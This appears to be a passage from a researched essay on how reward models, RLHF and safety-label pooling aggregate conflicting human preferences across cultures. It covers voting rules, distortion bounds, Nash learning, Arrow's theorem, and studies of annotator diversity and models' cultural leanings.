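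If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed both results by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The trained model almost always answered red when given all three colours and blue when given only red and blue.

The same arithmetic applies to moral advice. Suppose a son asks a chatbot what the doctor should tell his mother about her incurable cancer. One reply says the doctor should ask her how much she wants to know, another says to let the family decide, and a third says to tell her everything at once. Forty per cent of the annotators come from a culture that puts the patient first, and they rank asking first, telling second and letting the family decide last. The other 60 per cent come from a culture that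 puts the family first, and they rank letting the family decide first, asking second and telling last. Asking gets the highest score because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank letting the family decide last. Yet 60 per cent of the annotators would rather let the family decide.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this kind of result a failure, because they think a model should return what the majority prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe it more favourably. Borda count rewards broadly acceptable responses, and critics complain mainly that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. In the cancer example, asking the mother is nobody's last choice and is close to what the researchers in the Los Angeles survey recommended.

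Asking wins because the list happened to include the blunt reply, and that reason is harder to defend. Suppose the chatbot also generates a clumsier version of the advice to let the family decide. Everyone prefers the original version, but the family-first annotators still prefer the clumsy one to asking, while the patient-first annotators rank it last. The original family reply now has 11 wins and asking has 9, so the recommendation changes. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model can treat the number of paraphrases as evidence about what people want.

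A routine step in preparing the data can also change the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority label before training. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the original example, the family reply wins both of its contests, so it comes first. The step therefore switches the chatbot's advice from one culture's first choice to the other's, even if the engineer thinks of it as removing noise.

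Annotators can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the family-first annotators falsely claim to prefer the blunt reply to asking, asking drops from 7 wins to 4 and the family reply wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider it less pressing in AI training than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. Successful misreporting would also take coordination, since each annotator sees only a small part of the data.

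### Compromises that comparisons cannot reveal

Halpern and colleagues go further and describe the Borda winner as the response that no group of annotators strongly objects to, which is too generous. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example about a model that handles three kinds of query, which works equally well with three equal groups of annotators. Suppose the groups' satisfaction with three replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, is as follows.

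| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reply B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Reply C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Reply C is an excellent compromise. But if each group reliably chooses the reply it prefers, A wins four of its six pairwise comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. Standard training therefore picks A, which gives the third group nothing.

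Pairwise comparisons may not even reveal that a compromise exists. Suppose half the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is everybody's second choice. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank the replies B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but B is then the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons receives identical data from both populations. More of the same data does not help, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that researchers need rankings of three or more replies to identify hidden types of annotator.

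Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They first relabelled half of the data so that the prompt did not reveal which criterion had been used. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so less than 4 per cent of the time. With the combined data, scoring each response near the bottom of its estimated spread reduced the rate to 13 per cent in the better of two versions. The disagreement in this dataset came from annotators following different instructions, and the researchers did not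 test whether the method detects disagreements between cultures.

### Losing the strength of preferences

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rate their satisfaction with reply A 0.1 points higher than with reply B, and the other 40 per cent rate B 0.9 points higher than A. If everyone reliably chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons. But mean satisfaction is 0.30 points higher with B, because switching from A to B lowers the mean by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 through the majority's loss and raises it by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through the minority's gain.

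Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little reading but may keep a poorer student from learning how to pay for college.

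No algorithm can always recover the mean from comparisons, even reliable ones. If half the annotators prefer B by 3 and half prefer A by 1, the mean favours B, but if those strengths are swapped, it favours A. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

The mean and the Borda count can rank replies differently even if most annotators prefer the reply with the higher mean in every pair. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, three replies have mean values of 6, 2.8 and 2. Sixty per cent of annotators prefer the first reply to each of the others, and 90 per cent prefer the second to the third. The second reply has the highest Borda count because so many annotators prefer it to the third. The two rankings agree if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every reply, with no reply more divisive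 than another. This condition is unlikely to hold for moral questions that divide cultures.

A model trained to predict numerical ratings with the smallest squared error learns their mean. Such ratings would therefore solve the problem in principle, but only if people from different cultures use the rating scale in the same way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time annotators take to choose as another source of information.

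Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is also sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If strength counted, a group that felt intense disgust at a harmless practice could outweigh a larger group that mildly approved of it. Someone who wants everyone to have an equal say may therefore prefer a method that ignores strength, but should not call its result the average of people's values.

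### How much satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. Each person's satisfaction with a response x is a number u(x) between 0 and 1, and AvgUtil(x) is its mean over the population. The distortion of a training method is

the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable AvgUtil) / (AvgUtil that the method delivers),

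when the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case people get a third of the average satisfaction they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses somewhat randomly, following their own Bradley-Terry formula in which β(u(x) − u(y)) replaces the difference in scores. β is called the Bradley-Terry temperature, a misleading name because a higher β makes choices less random. If someone who is fully satisfied with one response and not at all with another still picks the second 1 per cent of the time, β is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6.

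Randomness in people's choices indicates how strong their preferences are, because people who hardly care choose almost at random. With β at 4.6, the 60 per cent who prefer A by 0.1 choose it only 61 per cent of the time, while the 40 per cent who prefer B by 0.9 choose it 98 per cent of the time. B therefore wins 63 per cent of comparisons overall, so the minority's stronger preference prevails. The majority prevails only when β exceeds about 16, where even people with a preference of 0.1 follow it five times in six. More careful annotators can therefore make the pooled result worse by this measure.

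This depends on β being the same for everyone, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in satisfaction. If annotators in one culture check their answers twice and those in another click quickly, mild preferences in the first will look the same as strong preferences in the second.

Some loss is unavoidable even with random choices. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which one reply is much better than the rest but can't be reliably identified. With β at 4.6, suppose 19 per cent of people value this special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81 per cent value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Mean satisfaction is 0.19 for the special reply and about 0.08 for each of the others. Yet every comparison splits almost evenly, because the 19 per cent choose the special reply reliably, while the 81 per cent have only a weak preference against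 it and choose almost at random. With slightly adjusted numbers the split is exactly even, so a method that sees one comparison per person can only guess which reply is special, and if there are many replies it will almost certainly guess wrong.

The worst case of this kind gives a lower limit on distortion of

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large.

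### What Nash learning guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, achieves this limit without using scores. It treats training as a game between two language models, in which a model wins when annotators prefer its response to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither model can win more often by changing its behaviour. By symmetry, the resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any model that training could have produced.

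The Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons against every model it could have become, including the one with the highest average satisfaction. To turn this into a guarantee about satisfaction, Gölz and colleagues enclose the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve between straight lines. The curve is steepest where two responses are equally good, with a slope of 0.25β, and its average slope from there to the greatest possible difference is lower. The ratio of the two slopes is the formula above, and it limits how far the best model's average satisfaction can exceed the Nash model's.

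The table compares the methods for large β. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its implicit reward gives it the same aggregation problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, direct preference optimisation is equivalent to standard training.

| | Free to leave the starting model | Held close to the starting model |
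|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Standard training and direct preference optimisation | between about β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |

With β at 4.6 and no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point, the worst-case distortion of standard training is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. Because this is the worst case over all possible populations, it does not show that chatbots now in use deliver only a fifth of the satisfaction they could.

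Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the average, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. In the cancer example with reliable choices, the Nash model always recommends leaving the matter to the family, because a majority prefers that to each alternative. This is the patient-first culture's last choice, whereas standard training recommends asking the mother. A cultural minority can therefore do worse under Nash learning than under standard training, even though Nash learning has the better guarantee.

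*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the Nash model has to vary its answer if no reply beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated three equal groups whose rankings of red, blue and green formed a cycle, with majorities preferring red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. Standard training settled arbitrarily on green, while a method from the Nash family chose each colour about a third of the time.

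### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, the final probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker. Suppose the starting model recommends the three replies in the cancer example equally often, and the scores are those fitted to the colours. When k is 1, the trained model recommends asking 51 per cent of the time, the family 38 per cent and telling 11 per cent. When k is 10, it recommends asking 95 per cent of the time. A strong penalty preserves some variety, but that variety comes from the starting model's probabilities and not from the annotators' views.

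The penalty can also make standard training pick the wrong reply. In a case modelled on one by Gölz and colleagues, 95 per cent of annotators value reply C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 5 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty prevents it from learning to, so in effect it can only choose between A and B. A is clearly better than B, with a mean satisfaction of 0.21 against 0.05, and it wins 70 per cent of direct comparisons between the two.

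But suppose the comparisons came from a different model that produces C a hundred times as often as either A or B. The reward model then learns about A and B mostly from their comparisons with C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins 5.9 per cent of the time and A only 5.1 per cent, because B has a few devoted supporters. So B gets the higher score, and people end up with a quarter of the satisfaction they could have had. Nash learning selects A, because it uses how A and B do against each other.

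When β is larger, the damage can be much worse. With β at 10, in a similar example with only one devoted supporter in 5,000 people, average satisfaction falls by a factor of about 500. This happens only if C appears tens of thousands of times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues say they do not know how bad standard training can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. Until this is known, the exponential result is mainly a warning against training one model on comparisons of another model's responses.

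### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

Some writers argue that better training could not help, because a coherent common objective for many people cannot exist. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) bases this claim on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, and concludes that no definition of what is best for a society can be all of coherent, fair and non-dictatorial.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take everybody's ranking of at least three options and produce a collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which no rule can meet together:

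- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking (weak Pareto).
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

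Majority voting on each pair fails to produce a ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle, as in the simulation with three equal groups. Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates independence, which is why removing green put blue ahead of red. So standard training is still subject to the theorem, and it violates independence, usually without anyone having decided that it should.

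The theorem does not support the broader conclusion, because Arrow's rules use only rankings. Mean satisfaction is a coherent objective that treats everyone alike and makes nobody a dictator, but it cannot be calculated from rankings. Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add different people's utilities. Anyone who agrees with him also has to reject distortion as a measure, since it depends on such sums. But judging that a poor student's need for a grant outweighs a rich student's boredom already involves the kind of comparison that Arrow ruled out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximising total welfare is an ordinary optimisation problem if a model's settings are described by their effects on people's welfare.

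Several of the conditions also fit AI training poorly, most clearly independence. Dai and Fleisig stress that a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, which it does by generalising from comparisons of other responses. A reward model that ranked two responses using only direct comparisons between them could not rank most pairs. A weaker form of independence is still reasonable to want, such as scores that do not change when someone adds a paraphrase.

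A chatbot also does not need a complete collective ranking, because it only has to give an answer, and that answer can vary from one occasion to the next. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that one method of choosing by lottery satisfies a probabilistic form of Arrow's conditions, and they show that Nash learning approximates this method.

Unrestricted domain may be too strong a condition as well. The countries in the Moral Machine study mostly agreed on which considerations count and in which direction, so developers will not meet every possible combination of rankings. If the options can be arranged along a single axis, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point, majority preferences never form a cycle. But developers cannot assume this for every prompt, and a rule for a general-purpose chatbot has to handle the exceptions.

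Dai and Fleisig also note that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible responses to a prompt are endless. This difference probably doesn't make the conditions easier to meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues about recurring elections, if no rule meets the conditions for one fixed list, presumably none does for lists that keep changing.

A developer who has only comparisons must still give up something that people could reasonably want. Dai and Fleisig say that which properties matter depends on the decision, and the theorem does not show which to prefer. For the son's question, Borda count favours asking his mother, while majority rule favours leaving it to the family. Mean satisfaction could favour either, depending on how much people in each culture mind the other culture's answer, which the comparisons may not show.

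## What pooling does to safety labels and trained models

The rule for combining answers, the choice of annotators and the replies they can choose from can each skew a pooled judgement. They are hard to tell apart because they can all lead to the same outcome. In the cancer example, Borda count made the chatbot recommend asking the mother, although most annotators preferred to leave the decision to the family. The chatbot would also have recommended asking her if the developer had recruited only annotators from the patient-first culture. If both cultures had taken part but no reply had suggested leaving the decision to the family, every annotator would have preferred asking her to telling her everything at once. The developer would then have seen complete agreement, and recruiting more family-first annotators would not have changed the recommendation.

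### Who rates the content

Safety labels are people's ratings of whether a post, an image or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether a rater's cultural zone, a cluster of countries on the cultural value map such as Latin America, helps to predict these ratings in their eight datasets. Some raters are harsh about everything and some items offend nearly everyone, so the researchers used multilevel models, which estimate a separate adjustment for each rater and each item. For ratings on a numerical scale, the model is

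rating = average + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + rater's adjustment + item's adjustment + error.

Including the cultural zone in the model improved its predictions in six of the eight datasets by more than chance would explain. In one of the two exceptions, 97 per cent of the raters came from a single zone, which left few raters from other zones to compare them with.

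On average, cultural zone accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation between raters that demographics had left unexplained, and at most 18.5 per cent. Raters from different zones could still disagree sharply about particular items despite this weak overall effect, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked for such items.

The researchers divided the value map into four quadrants and defined an item as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. A pool of raters without that quadrant would label the item safe. A few raters can't show for certain what most people in their quadrant think, so the researchers used the ratings to calculate H, the probability that more than half of a quadrant would call the item unsafe. A quadrant's score for an item is its own H multiplied by (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants with enough raters. The item counts as sensitive if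 one quadrant scores above 0.5.

One of their examples is a post that expresses disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asks how many more decades it will need "to wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. H is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.98, for the five and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, for the eight, so the score is 0.98. The other example is a post that wishes Uganda well in "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant considered it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival-oriented quadrant, which gives a score of 0.86.

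Even with raters from both quadrants, a simple majority vote would label the Church post safe, because only 5 of the 13 raters objected to it. The same rule would label the Uganda post harmful, with 12 of 20 votes. But if each quadrant counted equally, the Uganda post would pass as safe, because 73 per cent of one quadrant and 20 per cent of the other rated it harmful, an average of 47 per cent. A more diverse pool therefore helps only if the rule for combining ratings lets the new raters affect the label.

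Roughly 10 per cent of items were culturally sensitive. The rate was between 10.9 and 13.9 per cent in the four datasets that supplied nearly all the sensitive items, and 3 per cent in a dataset about the severity of harmful topics. Of the 915 sensitive items, 484 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant and 209 only to the secular, self-expressive one.

Saakyan and colleagues call this a false negative rate of roughly 10 per cent, which normally means that a test misses a tenth of all unsafe items. Their figure is instead a share of all the items that at least two quadrants rated, including the safe ones. It also combines the items that different quadrants would catch, so leaving out only one quadrant would miss fewer. In the largest dataset, of 4,453 possibly offensive texts, leaving out the traditional, survival-oriented raters would miss 6.5 per cent of items, while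 leaving out the secular, survival-oriented raters would miss 0.3 per cent.

With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3 per cent. Some items between the two thresholds may be there by chance, because a quadrant needs only three raters to count. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater has a 30 per cent chance of calling an item unsafe. If two raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and nobody in the other does, the score is 0.64. In this example, about 17 per cent of items would exceed the threshold of 0.5 by chance, but only 2 per cent would exceed 0.7. Chance should matter less in the four main datasets, which averaged between 26 and 52 raters per item. Even so, the 3 per cent is better evidence of real cultural disagreement than the 10 per cent.

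Saakyan and colleagues describe the result as a rough estimate. Three of the six datasets covered only two or three of the quadrants, which could make the estimated rate too high or too low, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of culture from those of age, gender and ethnicity. The quadrants are also crude, since one groups Confucian countries with Orthodox Europe.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether AI models could fill the gaps by imitating the missing raters. They trained two models on the ratings and only prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They used three of the datasets. Only one of these had ratings from all four quadrants, and on it no model did consistently better than calling everything unsafe. These were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. The trained models were more useful for finding items on which cultures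 were likely to disagree, which a developer could then send to human raters.

The people who compare chatbot replies can be just as unrepresentative. PRISM, a well-known preference dataset, has participants from 75 countries, but over 65 per cent of them are white and over 40 per cent come from the United States or Britain (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*). Covering the right countries is not enough either. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that their estimate of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its subgroups. The gap between students and poorer adults in Brazil and Philadelphia shows how large such a shift can be.

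### Which replies people can choose from

Suppose somebody tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that mentions the support of their faith, and others would want a secular one, such as a reply saying that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a preference dataset can miss what people want even if the right people take part. If the model that drafts the replies writes only secular ones, religious annotators can only choose the secular reply they like best. The data then contain nothing about faith, however many religious annotators the developer recruits.

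To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four replies. One reply was balanced, two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, and the fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. For 70 per cent of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of the cultural value map. The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival-oriented one as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each axis.

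In all five countries, people's scores clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive quadrant, and the models' scores matched only 41 per cent of people's scores.

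This way of counting matches is generous. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and counted everyone who scored at least that high on both, including people who were more secular and self-expressive than any model. But some of the variation between people is noise, because each person saw only about 14 prompts across the two axes and a few careless clicks could move someone into another quadrant. The models' bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies in Hindi.

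Developers usually produce candidate replies by running a model several times with some randomness. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies this way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional reply, and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it can change the wording of the replies without changing the values they express.

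Their remedy is to have one model write all four replies at once and to tell it that the replies should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent, and with a survival-oriented reply to 53 per cent, although the instruction did not mention these values.

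The researchers also tested whether the change affects what a model learns. Using prompts from PRISM, they had an AI judge simulate annotators who always prefer one value, such as tradition. When the judge chose between ordinary candidates, training barely moved a model towards that value, even if the candidates came from 21 different models. When it chose between deliberately different replies written by a single model, the fine-tuned models beat the original in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The simulated annotators had the same preferences in both cases, so the obstacle must have been the lack of choice among the ordinary candidates. The judge was imperfect, agreeing with human labels 78 to 86 per cent of the time, and it also scored the final models, but both weaknesses applied to all the conditions.

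Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same prompt, whereas PRISM has only one annotator per prompt.

A list of deliberately different replies is still not neutral. As in the cancer example, the winner can depend on which other replies are offered, so whoever writes the instruction to be diverse has some influence over the result. Agarwal and colleagues also object that PRISM and Community Alignment mainly record which reply people liked and do not isolate the values behind the choice. An annotator may pick the religious condolence because it is better written. Yao and colleagues therefore asked their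 participants which values should take priority in a situation, as well as what the answer should be.

### Near one pole, not in the middle

The 21 models in the five-country survey were well to one side of the participants, whose scores centred on the balanced replies, although a model trained on many people's judgements might be expected to end up in the middle. A true average of the participants would have been closer to most of them than the models were. The complaint that averaging has produced a view nobody holds is therefore wrong about these models, because many people hold the view in their replies, even though many others don't.

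Newer tests support part of this finding. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from the values surveys to 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several older or smaller ones. Two models refused to answer some questions, so the researchers could not place them on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, were all in the self-expressive half. On the other axis, six were in the secular half and four in the traditional half. The lean towards self-expression therefore seems more general than the lean towards secular values.

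A model's exact position means much less. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings of the prompt produced a different answer from the original wording. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options. The framing of a scenario shifted scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale, although the models stayed in much the same order. It is safer to say that one model is more secular than another than to say how secular either is.

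In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested newer models from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate how a population would divide over ten survey questions, and compared the results with surveys from 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. These default answers did not describe the global average, since a model that always answered from the centre of the map would have been closer, at an average of 0.40 units from each country.

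Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The models mostly kept countries as far apart as they are in the surveys, although Claude shrank the differences on the axis from traditional to secular values by about a third. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia. The models' portrayal of a country was typically several years out of date.

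This is a clear change from earlier results. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked whether models represent human values or average them. He gave versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen a moral questionnaire, naming one of 19 cultures each time. Llama 3.1 8B pulled the cultures towards a common mean, and Mistral 7B's answers did not differ significantly between cultures on 34 of the 36 questions. Münker used a different questionnaire and much smaller models, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model can't distinguish one culture's values from another's.

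Zhang and colleagues had already argued that models contain information about a wide range of values but do not express them by default. A user who never mentions a country still gets the default. Naming the country may also help less with advice than with survey questions, because Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to abstract value questionnaires only weakly predict what they prioritize in a concrete situation.

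### How researchers combine the ratings

The effects of pooling are easiest to study when the same people have rated the same items and only the pooling rule changes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6 per cent of these disagreements, all three considered the post harmful but differed over whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

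The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped substantially in 73 per cent of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They apparently noticed the same insult but gave it different weight, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for their disagreement.

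The researchers then trained a small language model, BERT, on the majority labels. It predicted the majority label correctly for 80 per cent of posts on which the annotators had agreed, but for only 58 per cent of disputed posts. The researchers also tried two ways of keeping the disagreement. First, they trained on the proportions of votes, so that a post with two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" counted as two thirds hate speech. This made almost no difference to accuracy. Second, they trained a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs, which reduced accuracy on disputed posts to 55 per cent.

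Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training cannot repair the damage and that researchers have to fix the problem earlier, when they design the labels. Their accuracy figures are weak support for this because they count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority, so a model that learned perfectly how people divide would score no higher for it. Averaging the 106 outputs also pools the annotators again at the last step. The confidence figures are more informative. When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the model with separate outputs. The majority labels used to train the first model did not show that these cases were disputed.

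HateXplain does not record who the annotators were, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with culture. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did record this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender, and used the ratings to train seven models. Men rated the replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. Training on the ratings of liberals instead of conservatives, or of white instead of black participants, raised scores for emotional awareness by a little under 0.05.

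The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect. About three people had rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained models on five versions of the same data.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

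Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Part of this advantage could come from having more data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply. The amount of data is an even more likely explanation for the last row, because people disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies, which left very few examples for the unanimous version.

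The contrast between averaging and majority voting is more informative, because both produce a single rating per reply. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. A plausible reason is that a mean partly reflects a strong objection. If two people rate a reply's toxicity at 1 and a third rates it at 5, the majority rating is 1 but the mean is 2.3, which the researchers would round to 2. A coarser scale also loses information. When they replaced the five-point scale with yes or no, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

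These results are stronger evidence against majority labels than against averages. They do not show that the better-performing models represent more people, because the outcome measured was a toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini. Someone who considers a blunt reply harmless might prefer the model with the smaller reduction in toxicity. The trained models were small (1 to 14 billion parameters), and we can learn little about how far apart cultures can be from two rich Western countries.

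### Models on questions that divide people

A trained model may give one answer where people give several. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children. Each dilemma comes with about 32 users' verdicts and their reasons. The researchers asked ten language models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the share of model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did.

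The models did well when nearly all the users agreed. The share from the best single models differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points across all the dilemmas, and by about 34 points on the most divisive ones. If people split evenly, a gap of that size means a model gives the same verdict 84 per cent of the time. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the gap only to about 30 points, presumably because the models tend to favour the same side.

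The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten. The two lists were nearly the same, and autonomy came first on both, but it accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could produce this pattern, because it rewards a model for giving the highest-scoring reply more often, even if that reply scored only slightly higher than the others. Russo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they improved the match between the models' verdicts and people's by 64 per cent by adding to each prompt a sample of the values that people cite on the topic. As with the countries on the value map, the models could produce a wider range of judgements than they did by default.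 All the human verdicts came from users of one English-language forum, so the study is about disagreement in general, not between cultures.

The best of those models, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, are now old. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) tested more recent ones and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the human majority in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. But the annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, so the older models would probably have done well on most of these cases too. The models also based their verdicts on different moral grounds from the annotators'. If those grounds lead to different verdicts in a new case, as a railway would have divided the supporters of Mongin's bridge, a model that has matched the majority so far may stop doing so.

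## When a middle position is an acceptable compromise

In the five-country survey of chatbot replies, people's choices clustered around the balanced ones, which makes a balanced reply a promising shared standard. But it is a compromise only if each group can accept it, and the researchers did not ask people who had chosen something else whether they could. A compromise may be no group's first choice, and people can accept it without believing that it is right.

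### Averages and thresholds

Suppose group A is 60 per cent of a population and group B is 40 per cent. They have to choose one of three options, which each group values from 0 to 10. Both groups give the middle option the same value, m.

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Middle option | m | m | m |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 4 |

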